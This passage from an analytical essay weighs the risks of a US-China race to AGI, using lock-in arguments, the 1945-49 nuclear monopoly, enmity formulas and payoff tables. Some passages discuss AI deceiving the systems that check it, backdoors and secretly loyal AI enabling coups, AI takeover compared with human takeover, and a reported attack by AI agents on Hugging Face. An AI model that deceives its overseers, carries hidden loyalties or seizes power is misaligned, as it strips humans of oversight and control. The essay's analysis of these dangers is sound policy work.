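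MacAskill isn't confident that any of these events will occur, but he thinks they are likely enough to plan for. He answers the objection that history has always been in flux by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always stops. Constant change in the past therefore doesn't guarantee constant change in the future. His reasons for expecting history to settle down soon don't come from this comparison but depend on AGI bringing an explosion of new technology.

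### What could go wrong for the winner

The obvious weakness is that the AI has to stay obedient for as long as the regime lasts. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes using the stored original to check its successors. That might work if the successors are only slightly more capable, but an old AGI checking a far more capable one could miss a deception, much as people could. The regime could avoid this by refusing to build anything the original can't check. However, it could safely stop improving its AI only if no rival was still improving theirs, so its safety at home may depend on its power over everybody else.

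The AI also has to obey somebody in particular. A conventional coup needs many officers to join it, but whoever gained command of an army of obedient robots could stage one without them. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence overturns the existing political and military authorities. A cyberattacker or a single engineer could prepare one by inserting a backdoor, a hidden way to take control of the system. Amadori and colleagues quote Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who worry that leaders of AI projects could make their systems secretly loyal to themselves. Since developers might derive a whole AI workforce from a few systems, one hidden loyalty could spread throughout it.

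Making the AI enforce a constitution instead of following one person's orders would reduce this danger. But the people in charge would first have to agree on the constitution, and each of them would have reason to fear that a colleague was about to take sole control. They would also have to accept a system that none of them could overrule later. The lock-in literature explains how such an institution could survive once it existed, but it gives less attention to how several ambitious people would avoid betraying each other in the months before that.

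Amadori and colleagues think this instability is especially serious for democracies, because anyone who controlled a superintelligence could ignore courts and voters. A democracy that raced to protect itself from foreign dictators might end up with a dictator of its own. But this objection does little to reassure the country that lost, because a sudden coup in Beijing or Washington would put a different person in charge of the same robots.

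To dominate its rivals permanently, the winner would also have to use its lead early, because they may later catch up or build defences. It would have to threaten or attack countries that had not attacked it, one of them probably armed with nuclear weapons. MacAskill points out that lock-in doesn't strictly require one country to dominate the others. Several countries could each use AI to make their own regimes permanent, and if defending territory became much easier than conquering it, the balance between them could also last indefinitely.

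That answer keeps lock-in but drops the assumption of a single winner. In a world of several locked-in powers, a country that came second would keep its own government, perhaps forever. People living under a bad government might be stuck with it, but the first country to build AGI wouldn't have conquered them.

MacAskill also thinks AGI could enforce treaties. Two countries could build all their police and military AI to obey an agreement, then inspect each other's systems to confirm that they do. Such inspections would require understanding an AI's weights far better than anyone does today. Aschenbrenner's doubts about treaties mainly concern the early period around superintelligence, so both men could be right. If reliable treaties might become possible later, a leader has less need to crush its rivals while it still can.

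### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American monopoly on atomic weapons, which lasted from July 1945 to August 1949, is the nearest historical test of whether a leader would stop its rivals. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a book chapter about the period, gives the size of the American stockpile.

| Year | Warheads | Total yield (megatons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 |
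| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 |

The entire 1949 stockpile had less than a third of the explosive power of the Castle Bravo test. The bombs were also hard to use. Until mid-1948, only about 30 to 35 aircraft could carry them, and those had to fly from foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. Assembling one bomb took 39 people nearly two days. All the teams together could prepare two bombs a day, so preparing 50 would have taken 25 days. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack, and no crew hit its target.

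The Soviet army was much stronger than the Western forces in Europe. American planners expected it to overrun the continent within six months, and some thought within two. According to Holloway, a committee set up by the American military chiefs concluded in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. So the United States had a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon without a decisive strategic advantage. People who think AGI would bring such an advantage can fairly say that this case doesn't test whether it would last.

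The United States first tried to control atomic technology by agreement. In June 1946 its representative Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic work, starting with the uranium mines, and inspect everything else. No country would be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working.

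The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with the bombs banned and destroyed first, and it refused to give up its veto. From the Soviet side, the Baruch Plan would have stopped their project immediately in return for an American promise to disarm later. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and the negotiations failed. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China has a similar weakness.

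Some Americans and Britons proposed using force or threatening it. General Groves of the Manhattan Project argued in a 1946 memorandum that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country that wasn't a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. In August 1950, a year after the monopoly ended, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said in a speech that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel peace. Harry Truman's government disowned the speech, and Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators.

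The military argument against preventive war was as strong as the moral one. NSC 68, a 1950 review of American strategy, concluded that an atomic attack wouldn't make the Kremlin surrender and that Soviet forces could still dominate most of Europe and Asia. It also said that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. The government had felt little urgency earlier because, as Holloway notes, it didn't expect the American atomic monopoly to end so soon.

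Truman never explicitly threatened the Soviet Union with the bomb, but Soviet leaders still had to consider it. Stalin dropped his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran and stopped pressing Turkey for control of its straits. When he blockaded West Berlin in June 1948, he left the air routes open, and Soviet officials kept helping to manage the flights that were defeating the blockade. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes some of this caution to the bomb, but notes that there is little direct evidence of how it affected Soviet decisions about Berlin.

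The American nuclear monopoly didn't prevent the Berlin blockade, loosen Soviet control of Eastern Europe or stop the Soviet bomb. Holloway thinks it made Stalin more cautious about war but also more stubborn in negotiations, because he feared any concession would look like weakness and invite more pressure. When foreign ministers met in London in September 1945, weeks after Hiroshima, the Soviets were less flexible than before, although the Americans had hoped for the opposite. A country that tried to use an AI lead to make others obey could meet the same reaction.

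This matches the broader pattern that the political scientists Sechser and Fuhrmann found in *Standoffs*. They analyse 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one or more countries demanded that another change its behaviour and threatened force if it refused. Countries with nuclear weapons succeeded no more often than countries without them, even when the target had none. The data leave out demands between countries already at war, so Japan's surrender in 1945 doesn't count as a success.

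Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are useful for punishing an opponent but not for taking what it has. A bomb might destroy the city a government hopes to seize. Using one would also bring sanctions, create new enemies and lead more countries to want bombs, and few demands are worth that. Targets know this, so they often refuse the demands.

Espionage shortened the monopoly. Soviet sources at Los Alamos, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on the design of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy. Historians usually estimate that this saved the Soviet Union a year or two. Without spies, the monopoly might have lasted five or six years instead of four, still far from permanent. Soviet scientists could have designed a bomb themselves, and even with the stolen design they had to find uranium and build reactors in a country devastated by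 war. Holloway notes that the test on 29 August 1949 came 20 months later than the Soviet government had planned and several years earlier than the CIA thought probable.

### Why AGI might differ from the bomb

Defenders of the winner-take-all belief can point out that an atomic bomb doesn't help anyone invent a better one, whereas AI can do AI research. They can also say that AGI would be easier to use against a rival programme. To stop the Soviet project by force, the United States would have had to find and destroy secret plants, and repeat the attacks whenever the Soviets rebuilt, but it lacked detailed information about targets. A superintelligence might watch for new data centres and disable them by hacking, perhaps without killing anyone. If so, the findings in *Standoffs* would be a poor guide to AGI, because threats of limited sabotage are much easier to believe than threats to destroy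 a city.

The United States didn't stop the Soviet Union from building nuclear weapons, even though the Soviet Union had none when the American monopoly began. An AI rival would be harder to stop in this respect, because China and the United States both already have nuclear weapons. If one of them led in AI and wanted to shut down the other's programme, it would have to disarm the other first, or be sure that the other wouldn't treat the sabotage as an act of war.

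Political decisions may not speed up as much as research does. Truman had four years to decide whether to use force against the Soviet atomic bomb project. A president whose country was four months ahead in AI would have only that long to trust the new system, accept the risk of nuclear war and persuade the government to go along. A dictator might decide faster, and a government that had planned for years to act at that moment would need less time. AI advisers could help with the planning, but the choice would still be as frightening.

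Aschenbrenner takes a more hopeful lesson from the nuclear age. His proposed deal with China follows the American approach to limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, which offered peaceful technology in exchange for restraint and was backed by American military power. He calls this the only path "that's been shown to work". That approach helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries to nine. But five countries, including the United States' main rival, the Soviet Union, had already tested bombs when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the treaty let them keep their weapons.

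## How bad a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster

Even if a country were certain that its rival would dominate the world permanently, it would have to judge how bad the rival's rule would be before deciding how much danger to accept to prevent it. This is b in the earlier formula for enmity, where 1 is as bad as a disaster. Once permanent rule is certain, enmity equals b. The earlier examples set b at 0.9 for illustration, but there are arguments for values below 0.1 and even above 1.

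### The case for a number near 1

Aschenbrenner's evidence in *Situational Awareness* is the Chinese Communist Party's record. He quotes estimates of 40 to 80 million victims under Mao Zedong, from starvation, persecution, prison labour and mass executions. More recently, the Party has crushed a free Hong Kong, built DNA databases and routed text messages through a censor. Police have brought in families because a child living abroad went to a protest. Aschenbrenner adds that the Party openly seeks a world order centred on China and wants to take Taiwan by force and "reeducate" its people.

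Estimates of how bad a Chinese victory would be depend on which part of China's record they use. Mao died in 1976, and the famine of 1959 to 1961 caused the largest share of the deaths under his rule. China today is repressive, but most of its 1.4 billion people can work, marry and raise children without much trouble from the police. The mass detention of Uyghurs is probably a better guide than daily life in Shanghai to how China would treat foreigners who resisted its rule.

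The famine also illustrates Aschenbrenner's argument about error correction. Local officials reported harvests that didn't exist, and in 1959 Mao purged his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the policy. The Party eventually changed course, and after Mao's death it dropped much of his economic programme. If obedient AI had kept Mao in power forever, the later reforms might never have happened. The argument applies even to a well-meaning rival, because it would still make mistakes and nobody could force it to fix them.

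Some philosophers put permanent tyranny in the same category as extinction. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. One of its examples is a stable, repressive world government that achieves only a small part of the good it could. *The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) counts an "unrecoverable dystopia" as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction and the permanent collapse of civilisation. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord described "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has taken global power and enslaved people.

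Ord says such a world would have "little or no value". If so, b is close to 1 by definition, but only if the rival's rule would fit that description. The EA Forum wiki defines a dystopia a little less strictly, as a civilisation devoid of *most* value. A world that kept a tenth of its value would qualify, with b at 0.9. A world that kept 60% would be a terrible loss, but b would be only 0.4. So even if tyranny and extinction both count as existential catastrophes, they may not be equally bad.

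In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks whether such a catastrophe should be defined by lost potential or lost expected value. The choice matters for a regime that will probably last but might fall. Under that regime, humanity would keep its potential, because it could still recover, but would lose much of its expected value. A government deciding how much risk to run should use expected value, which counts a small chance of recovery as a small benefit.

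Ord also distinguishes dystopias that nobody wants, dystopias that some people force on others, and dystopias that most people living in them want. A conquered world would start as the forced kind, but it could become the wanted kind if the regime shaped what children grew up to value, a possibility MacAskill raised. *Calamity Theory*, in its chapter *Endgame Philosophy*, quotes Hannah Arendt's view that totalitarian ideologies aim at "the transformation of human nature". It is hard to say whether contented subjects would make such a world better or worse. Someone who thinks they would make it worse has a reason to put b near 1 even if the regime no longer needed prisons.

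### Could a human dictator be worse than an AI takeover?

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that a rival's victory could plausibly be worse than a disaster (b > 1) if the disaster is an AI takeover. He expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. He says people fall far short of those standards, while current models are much nicer, more patient and more honest. An AI takeover that left people alive and treated them decently could then be better than rule by a human tyrant.

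Davidson calls *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* a rough note. One difficulty with the comparison is that whoever takes over the world is unlikely to be typical. One commenter points out that we know much less about what AI systems will value than about what people value, so the worst AI could be much worse than the worst human.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's values average 5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and AI systems' values average 6 with a standard deviation of 3. If both follow a bell curve, the worst twentieth of people score below about 3.4, and the worst twentieth of AI systems below about 1.1. If only the worst of each group seize power, an AI takeover is worse than a human one, even though the average AI is better than the average person.

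Another participant in the LessWrong discussion of the note recalled that several people there had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. Davidson also wrote before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and that attack is a reason to be careful about judging future systems by how politely today's chatbots behave. His argument doesn't apply to extinction, because a tyrant needs, or at least wants, people to rule.

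### The case for a lower number

Health economists sometimes measure how bad an illness is by asking patients the highest risk of death they would accept for a guaranteed cure. A patient who would accept at most 10% is treating the illness as a tenth as bad as death. Enmity is, similarly, the highest risk of disaster a country would accept to be sure of avoiding a rival's rule.

Setting b at 0.9 therefore means preferring an 89% chance of disaster, which could be human extinction, to certain life under the rival. Some people might choose this, and some East Germans risked being shot to cross the Berlin Wall. But they were risking their own lives, whereas a government that accepts a chance of extinction also accepts it for people who would rather live under the rival and for children too young to have an opinion.

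People under bad governments lose a great deal, but they still have friends and families, and many would say their lives are worth living. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) use a simple model of a treaty between two powers that scores losing an AI race the same as a catastrophe. They call this unrealistic, because states would probably "prefer to be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs". They offer no evidence that states have this preference, but it seems right for most countries.

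The case for rating a rival's victory as less bad than a disaster assumes that the rival wants to rule people rather than exterminate them. For anyone the winner meant to kill, defeat would be as bad as a disaster. Aschenbrenner, for example, mentions bioweapons that could target particular ethnic groups.

The case is stronger if the rival's rule might end. Bostrom writes that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but "endurable", in the sense that humanity could eventually recover. He adds that it could still be the end for many individuals and persecuted groups. Recovery remains possible unless lock-in is complete, and the more likely recovery is, the lower b is.

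The evidence is consistent with a wide range of estimates for how bad a rival's victory would be relative to a disaster. An estimate near 1, meaning the two are about equally bad, would be right only if the winning regime permanently destroyed nearly everything people value, almost everywhere. The Chinese Communist Party's present rule inside China is bad, but it doesn't do that.

### Putting defeat and disaster on one scale

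In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a safe defeat costs W and a disaster costs 1 + C, both counted down from a country's own success. Enmity is the first cost divided by the second:

e = W/(1 + C)

C has no upper limit, so enmity under total defeat (W = 1) varies widely with how bad a disaster is. Enmity is 1 if C is 0, 0.1 if a disaster is ten times as bad as total defeat (C = 9), and 0.01 if it is a hundred times as bad (C = 99). In the simplest case, Compton's threshold of three in a million implies a disaster more than 300,000 times as bad as defeat.

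A person can believe that the winner takes everything and still refuse to run much risk, because "we would lose everything" describes only how bad a rival's victory would be (W), not how bad a disaster would be (C).

One reason to make C very large is that a disaster could wipe out all future generations. The New York Review of Books describes how the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the first war, because killing the last 1% would also destroy humanity's entire future. He guessed that most people would think the opposite.

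Someone who cares about the distant future can still have an enmity well above 0, because a rival's permanent rule would harm the same future generations as a disaster would. Giving those generations more weight therefore makes both outcomes worse. For example, if civilisation could last 10,000 years and the rival's rule destroyed 40% of the value of each year, defeat would mean losing 40% of the value of the whole period.

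| Years that count | Enmity if the rule lasts 100 years | Enmity if the rule never ends |
|---|---|---|
| The next 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| All 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.4 |

Counting the distant future makes it look a hundred times less worthwhile to risk extinction to prevent a century of foreign rule, but it doesn't change the comparison for permanent rule. To have an enmity of 0.01 against permanent rule, someone would have to believe that the rival's world would keep 99% of the value of their own side's. People who care most about future generations should therefore be especially interested in whether lock-in is possible. In this example, if they give lock-in a 10% chance and expect the rule to last a century otherwise, their enmity is about 0.04.

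The comparison also depends on the size of the disaster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or does comparable moral harm. The world could recover from many events of that size, and a permanent tyranny might well be worse than one of them. A government that compares a rival's rule with "AI catastrophe" therefore needs to specify how severe a catastrophe it means.

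These judgements can change the decision even for someone who believes nearly all of the winner-take-all argument. If the government that was 90% confident in each of the first three links lowers b from 0.9 to 0.4, its enmity falls from 67% to about 31%. If it lowers b to 0.1, enmity falls to about 9%.

### When less fear makes a gamble more tempting

Lower enmity makes a country less willing to run risks when the alternative is letting its rival win. But it can make the country more willing to run them if the alternative is keeping an agreement in which nobody wins.

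In Aarne and Petrie's model, two powers have agreed to limit AI development, and each considers cheating. Keeping the balance of power is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0. If cheating starts a race with a 10% chance of catastrophe, a power gains by cheating only if it has more than a 74% chance of winning any race that ends safely. If defeat is instead worth 0.5, half as much as the balance, that threshold falls to 61% because a power loses less when its rival wins.

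Aarne and Petrie recognise that this could make cheating more tempting, and they say their result is sensitive to the value of winning. They set this value at 1.5, as a compromise between a figure near 1, for a state that mostly wants to keep what it has, and one that could be anywhere from 2 to 10, for a state that values every extra piece of territory equally. A government with little fear of its rival could therefore still break an agreement out of ambition.

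### The winner's own citizens

The scale also assumes that a country's own victory is worth 1 to its people. Aschenbrenner gives a reason to doubt this when he writes that it will be difficult for "anyone to resist the terrible temptation" to use superintelligence to crush opposition. He hopes that the wisdom of the American founders will prevail, and a country racing to avoid dictatorship would be relying on the same hope.

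The winner's own country also faces the risk that whoever controls obedient AI will stage a coup. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) calls this risk "comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected".

Suppose that after a safe victory there is a chance h that a small group at home takes power permanently, and that this would be exactly as bad as the rival's rule. Victory is then worth 1 − h·e on average, where e is still measured against a victory with no such takeover. If the rival's project is safe and the country is sure to win by hurrying, the acceptable risk becomes:

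acceptable risk = 1 − (1 − e)/(1 − h·e)

| Enmity | No chance of a takeover at home | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 26% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 44% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 88% | 82% |

The risk of a takeover at home matters a lot to people with moderate views of the rival, but surprisingly little to people who think its rule would be almost as bad as a disaster. Someone in the bottom row would accept a very large risk for even a 50% chance of staying free. To persuade that person, a critic of racing has to show that a takeover at home is nearly certain or that b is lower.

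The table treats h as fixed, but racing could raise it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to hold anyone accountable. A secret project controlled by a few people would make a coup easier to prepare. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* adds that a coup attempt could make it easier for misaligned AI to seize power. The plotters would have to trust their systems with the takeover and couldn't easily ask other people to check them. This would also raise the chance of a disaster.

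Even without a coup, the winner might make choices that nobody could later undo. A careless democracy, for example, could lock in the wrong values and make the world permanently worse. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this outcome a "mistopia", a word they borrow from MacAskill.

A victory at home and a rival's victory would still not be equal. In a democracy, courts, elections and a free press would at least give people a chance to stop a takeover, while one party already rules China. But a supporter of racing should compare the rival's likely rule with what would probably follow victory at home, including the bad outcomes, rather than with a liberal democracy that has survived superintelligence unharmed.

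### Whose losses count?

A national leader may have more to lose from defeat than the citizens do. Roussel and colleagues treat each state as one rational player, but they note that real policy comes from many people with their own aims, such as a party trying to win the next presidential election. A dictator who expected the victor to execute him might see little difference for himself between defeat and extinction. His enmity could be close to 1 while that of most of his subjects was much lower, and he would decide what the state does.

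Countries outside the race share the danger of a disaster but don't decide how much risk to take. How much risk they would accept to change the winner depends on how much better one winner would be for them than the other.

The following table uses invented values to show the size of the gap. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and a victory by one's own side is worth 1.

| Group | Share of world population | Value of an American victory | Value of a Chinese victory | Enmity towards the less preferred winner |
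|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | 4% | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Chinese people | 17% | 0.4 | 1 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 79% | 0.7 | 0.6 | 14% |

The last group slightly prefers an American victory. A rival's victory would leave it 0.1 worse off and a disaster 0.7 worse off, so its enmity is 0.1/0.7, or about 14%. In the simplest case, either competitor would accept a 30% chance of disaster to stop the other. Nearly four fifths of humanity would think that risk far too high.

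If each person's value counts equally, the average is about 0.66 for either winner. The fears of Americans and Chinese people largely cancel out, so a decision-maker acting for the whole world would accept almost no risk to change who wins. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish the claim that racing serves a nation's interests from the claim that it is morally right. On a view that counts everyone, racing is morally right only if one country's victory would be much better for the world.

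Aschenbrenner could object that the table rates a Chinese victory too highly, because the Party represses people in China too. If Chinese people would do equally well under either winner, with a value of 0.7 in both cases, the world's enmity towards a Chinese victory rises to about 14%. That would justify some risk, though much less than the 60% that Americans would accept on their own behalf.

A stronger reply is that other countries would also live under the winner, and some would have more at stake than Americans do. If an American victory were worth 0.8 to people in Taiwan and a Chinese one only 0.2, their enmity would be 75%. Countries that have been on bad terms with Washington for decades might feel the same way about an American victory. Grouping all these countries in one row hides these differences.

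The reply shows that third countries have good reason to care about the race, but not that they should want anyone to run large risks to win it. That depends on how much the possible winners differ. If both would govern a country equally badly, it has no reason to risk a disaster so that one wins instead of the other, however much it dreads them both. It might prefer that nobody won. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. A country that highly valued its independence might oppose even a perfectly safe American victory unless it expected a generous share of the benefits.

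Third countries currently have little power to refuse. Aarne and Petrie discuss AI chips with built-in processors that enforce agreed rules, which would need regular renewal by a set of approvers. Any approver could halt frontier AI development by withholding its signature. Aarne and Petrie say this could be seen as justified, because all major stakeholders would have to consent to something that might affect humanity's survival. But one of their examples of a small group of approvers is three major states or blocs, which could leave most people in the table's last row without a veto.

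## Whether the rival is racing, and how one side's beliefs change the other's

A government may rightly dread its rival's victory but have little reason to hurry if holding back wouldn't let the rival win. The rival may not be trying to build AGI quickly, or it may be willing to stop if the other side does. Holding back could then lead to some years in which nobody has AGI, whereas the simplest version of the acceptable-risk formula assumed that the rival would win.

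Suppose that outcome is worth 0.95 on the usual scale, slightly less than a safe victory because the benefits of AGI arrive later. Let a be the chance that the rival wins if the country holds back. If the rival's project is safe and the country is sure to win by hurrying, then:

acceptable risk = a·e + (1 − a)·0.05

The table applies this to two governments from the earlier examples. One is 90% confident in each of the first three links of the winner-take-all belief and has an enmity of about 0.67. The other is 50% confident in each and has an enmity of about 0.16.

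| Chance that the rival wins if the country holds back | Acceptable risk, enmity of 0.67 | Acceptable risk, enmity of 0.16 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 67% | 16% |
| 50% | 36% | 10% |
| 20% | 17% | 7% |

A government with an enmity of 0.67 thinks its rival's rule would be terrible and probably permanent. If it gives the rival a 20% chance of winning, it would accept only about a quarter of the risk it would accept if it thought the rival was certain to win. Scott Bessent's remark that "China won't pause", taken literally, puts China's chance of winning at or near 100%, so the risk worth accepting depends heavily on whether he is right.

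### What China seems to be aiming for

Most of what China's government publishes about AI is about using it. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, issued "AI Plus" guidelines with targets of more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. A government trying to reach AGI first would more naturally set targets for research and computing power. But a government can pursue both AGI and wide adoption, and a country that uses AI widely in its factories and army might gain a military advantage without ever having the best model.

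Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, examined China's aims in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report his finding that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence about its investments supports the view that it is pursuing an AGI race. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

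Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also point to general signs that nobody is in a full race yet. Governments invest fairly little in the most advanced AI, researchers still move between laboratories and countries, and developers publish the weights of many leading models. A government that expected the winner to rule the world would be unlikely to let its companies give away their best models. But publishing weights is also a cheap way for a company that is behind to win users, so openness may reflect commercial strategy more than a lack of intent to race.

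Chinese companies have been much more explicit about AGI than the government has. Amadori and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had made AGI the company's primary objective. In September 2025 Wu presented a roadmap to superintelligence. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI.

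In January 2025 the state also set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, less than a sixth of what Alibaba alone planned to spend. This comparison fits the claim that governments are not leading the effort, although it leaves out local governments, state banks and the large subsidies for chipmaking.

A company can want AGI for profit or scientific ambition, with no plan for its government to dominate anyone. But the Chinese Communist Party could later take control of a successful model. So the ambitions of Alibaba and DeepSeek raise the chance that China would get AGI first if the United States held back, even if they are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders currently intend.

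China's chip purchases are another clue to whether it is racing. The United States lets Chinese companies buy, under licence, Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's best. Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China had ordered few of them because it was trying to build its own chip industry, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government that thought the next few months would decide everything would probably buy every chip it could get. Building a domestic industry takes years, which makes more sense for a country that expects a long competition.

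This evidence isn't conclusive either. Chinese organisations can also rent computing power in data centres abroad, a practice American officials moved to restrict on 16 November. Bessent, who thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, has a reason to present American policy as a success.

The public evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI and that some of its companies want AGI, but that its government has not organised a crash programme to build it first. A secret programme would leave fewer traces, but one at the frontier would need so many chips and so much electricity that it would be difficult to hide completely.

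People on opposite sides of the argument may disagree less about the present than they seem to. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 about what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised for AGI, which implies that it hadn't yet done so. Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks it plausible that AI could eventually reach a stage where the leader can consolidate its advantage indefinitely. They disagree more about whether China will start a crash programme regardless of what the United States does.

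### Two readings of the same game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use payoff tables to show how much depends on this. Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. The middle column below shows how supporters of racing rank the outcomes, and the right-hand column shows the philosophers' own ranking. Higher numbers are better, but only their order matters.

| What the countries do | As supporters of racing see it | As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it |
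|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 5 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival holds back, a country gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3 by holding back. Even a country that was certain its rival would hold back would still want to race, so trust doesn't solve the problem.

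The right-hand column is a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt. If its rival races, a country still does better by racing, getting 1 instead of 0. But if the rival holds back, the country gets 5 by holding back too and only 3 by racing, so each country races only if it expects the other to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get from one column to the other in three steps:

1. They lower the value of both countries racing from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely.
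2. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage.
3. They raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate can reduce the dangers of AI together and also avoid a military confrontation.

The case against racing depends mostly on the third step. After the first two, racing alone and mutual restraint are both worth 3, so a country would lose nothing by racing if its rival held back and would gain by racing if its rival raced too. Someone who accepts the doubts about a decisive advantage but expects little from cooperation would still have reason to race. The paper lists many possible forms of cooperation, such as joint work on safety techniques and agreed tests for dangerous models, but does not estimate how likely governments are to achieve them.

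### How much trust restraint requires

One can use the enmity scale to work out how confident a country would have to be in its rival's restraint. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 0.95, a country racing alone is sure to win, and two racing countries each have an equal chance of winning. Suppose also that racing carries the same chance of disaster whoever wins.

A country that races alone then gets a payoff of 1 minus the chance of disaster. If that chance is below 5%, racing alone is better than mutual restraint, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma for both example governments. If it is above 5%, the game becomes a trust dilemma. How much the two countries fear each other determines how much trust they need in the trust dilemma, but it doesn't change the 5% boundary.

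The next table gives the confidence in the rival's restraint above which a country does better by holding back.

| Chance of disaster from racing | Confidence needed, enmity of 0.16 | Confidence needed, enmity of 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Races regardless | Races regardless |
| 15% | 40% | 74% |
| 30% | 18% | 48% |

At a 15% chance of disaster, a government that is 60% confident its rival will hold back would also hold back if its enmity were 0.16, but would race if its enmity were 0.67, because it would then have more to lose if it were wrong about the rival. A greater danger lowers the confidence a government needs to hold back, because racing becomes less attractive even for a country that would win.

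Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's tables leave out their point that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If two countries racing were much more dangerous than one, a country could be worse off racing its rival than letting it win. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did, and neither side would need to trust the other. Roussel and colleagues call a similar world Safe Harmony.

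### How fear passes between governments

In a trust dilemma, a small change in what one government expects can change what both governments do. Suppose two governments each have an enmity of 0.67, face a 15% chance of disaster and are 80% confident that the other will hold back. Both hold back, because each needs only 74% confidence to do so. A minister in one country then says publicly that nothing will matter if the other country wins. The other government takes this as a sign that a race is coming, and its confidence falls to 70%. It starts to race and the minister's own government follows, although neither has learned anything new about AI.

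The winner-take-all belief makes this outcome more likely in two ways. Each side needs to be more confident that the other will hold back before it can do so itself. Each side also has less reason for that confidence, because a government that knows its rival holds the belief will expect that rival to be quick to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue that a country that races gives its rival a reason to fear domination and may also wrongly convince it that mutual restraint is impossible. They warn that racing could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Rendall and colleagues say that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race to superintelligence, and that it could goad Beijing into one.

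It is hard to know whether American talk has already affected Chinese policy, and Chinese leaders also have American actions to consider. Transformer reports that in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment to make them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that slowing down competitors is one of the two main priorities of a country that wants to race. American officials might see chip controls as a way to gain time for safety research, but Chinese leaders could see them as part of an attempt to win.

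But American policy has been inconsistent. Rendall and colleagues cite the decision to allow H200 sales as evidence that the United States hasn't fully adopted a racing posture. An observer in Beijing would have to weigh that decision against the restrictions of November 2026, much as an observer in Washington has to weigh Alibaba's roadmap against the State Council's adoption targets.

Supporters of racing can reply that China will make its own decision. If the Party comes to believe that AGI brings dominance, it may race however restrained the United States has been, and American restraint will only have wasted time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race no matter what. They think such certainty is unrealistic, which seems right while the evidence of a Chinese crash programme is so thin. But a government doesn't need certainty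 to prefer racing. At an enmity of 0.67 and a 15% danger, racing is preferable if the chance that the rival will race is above about 26%.

### The Manhattan Trap

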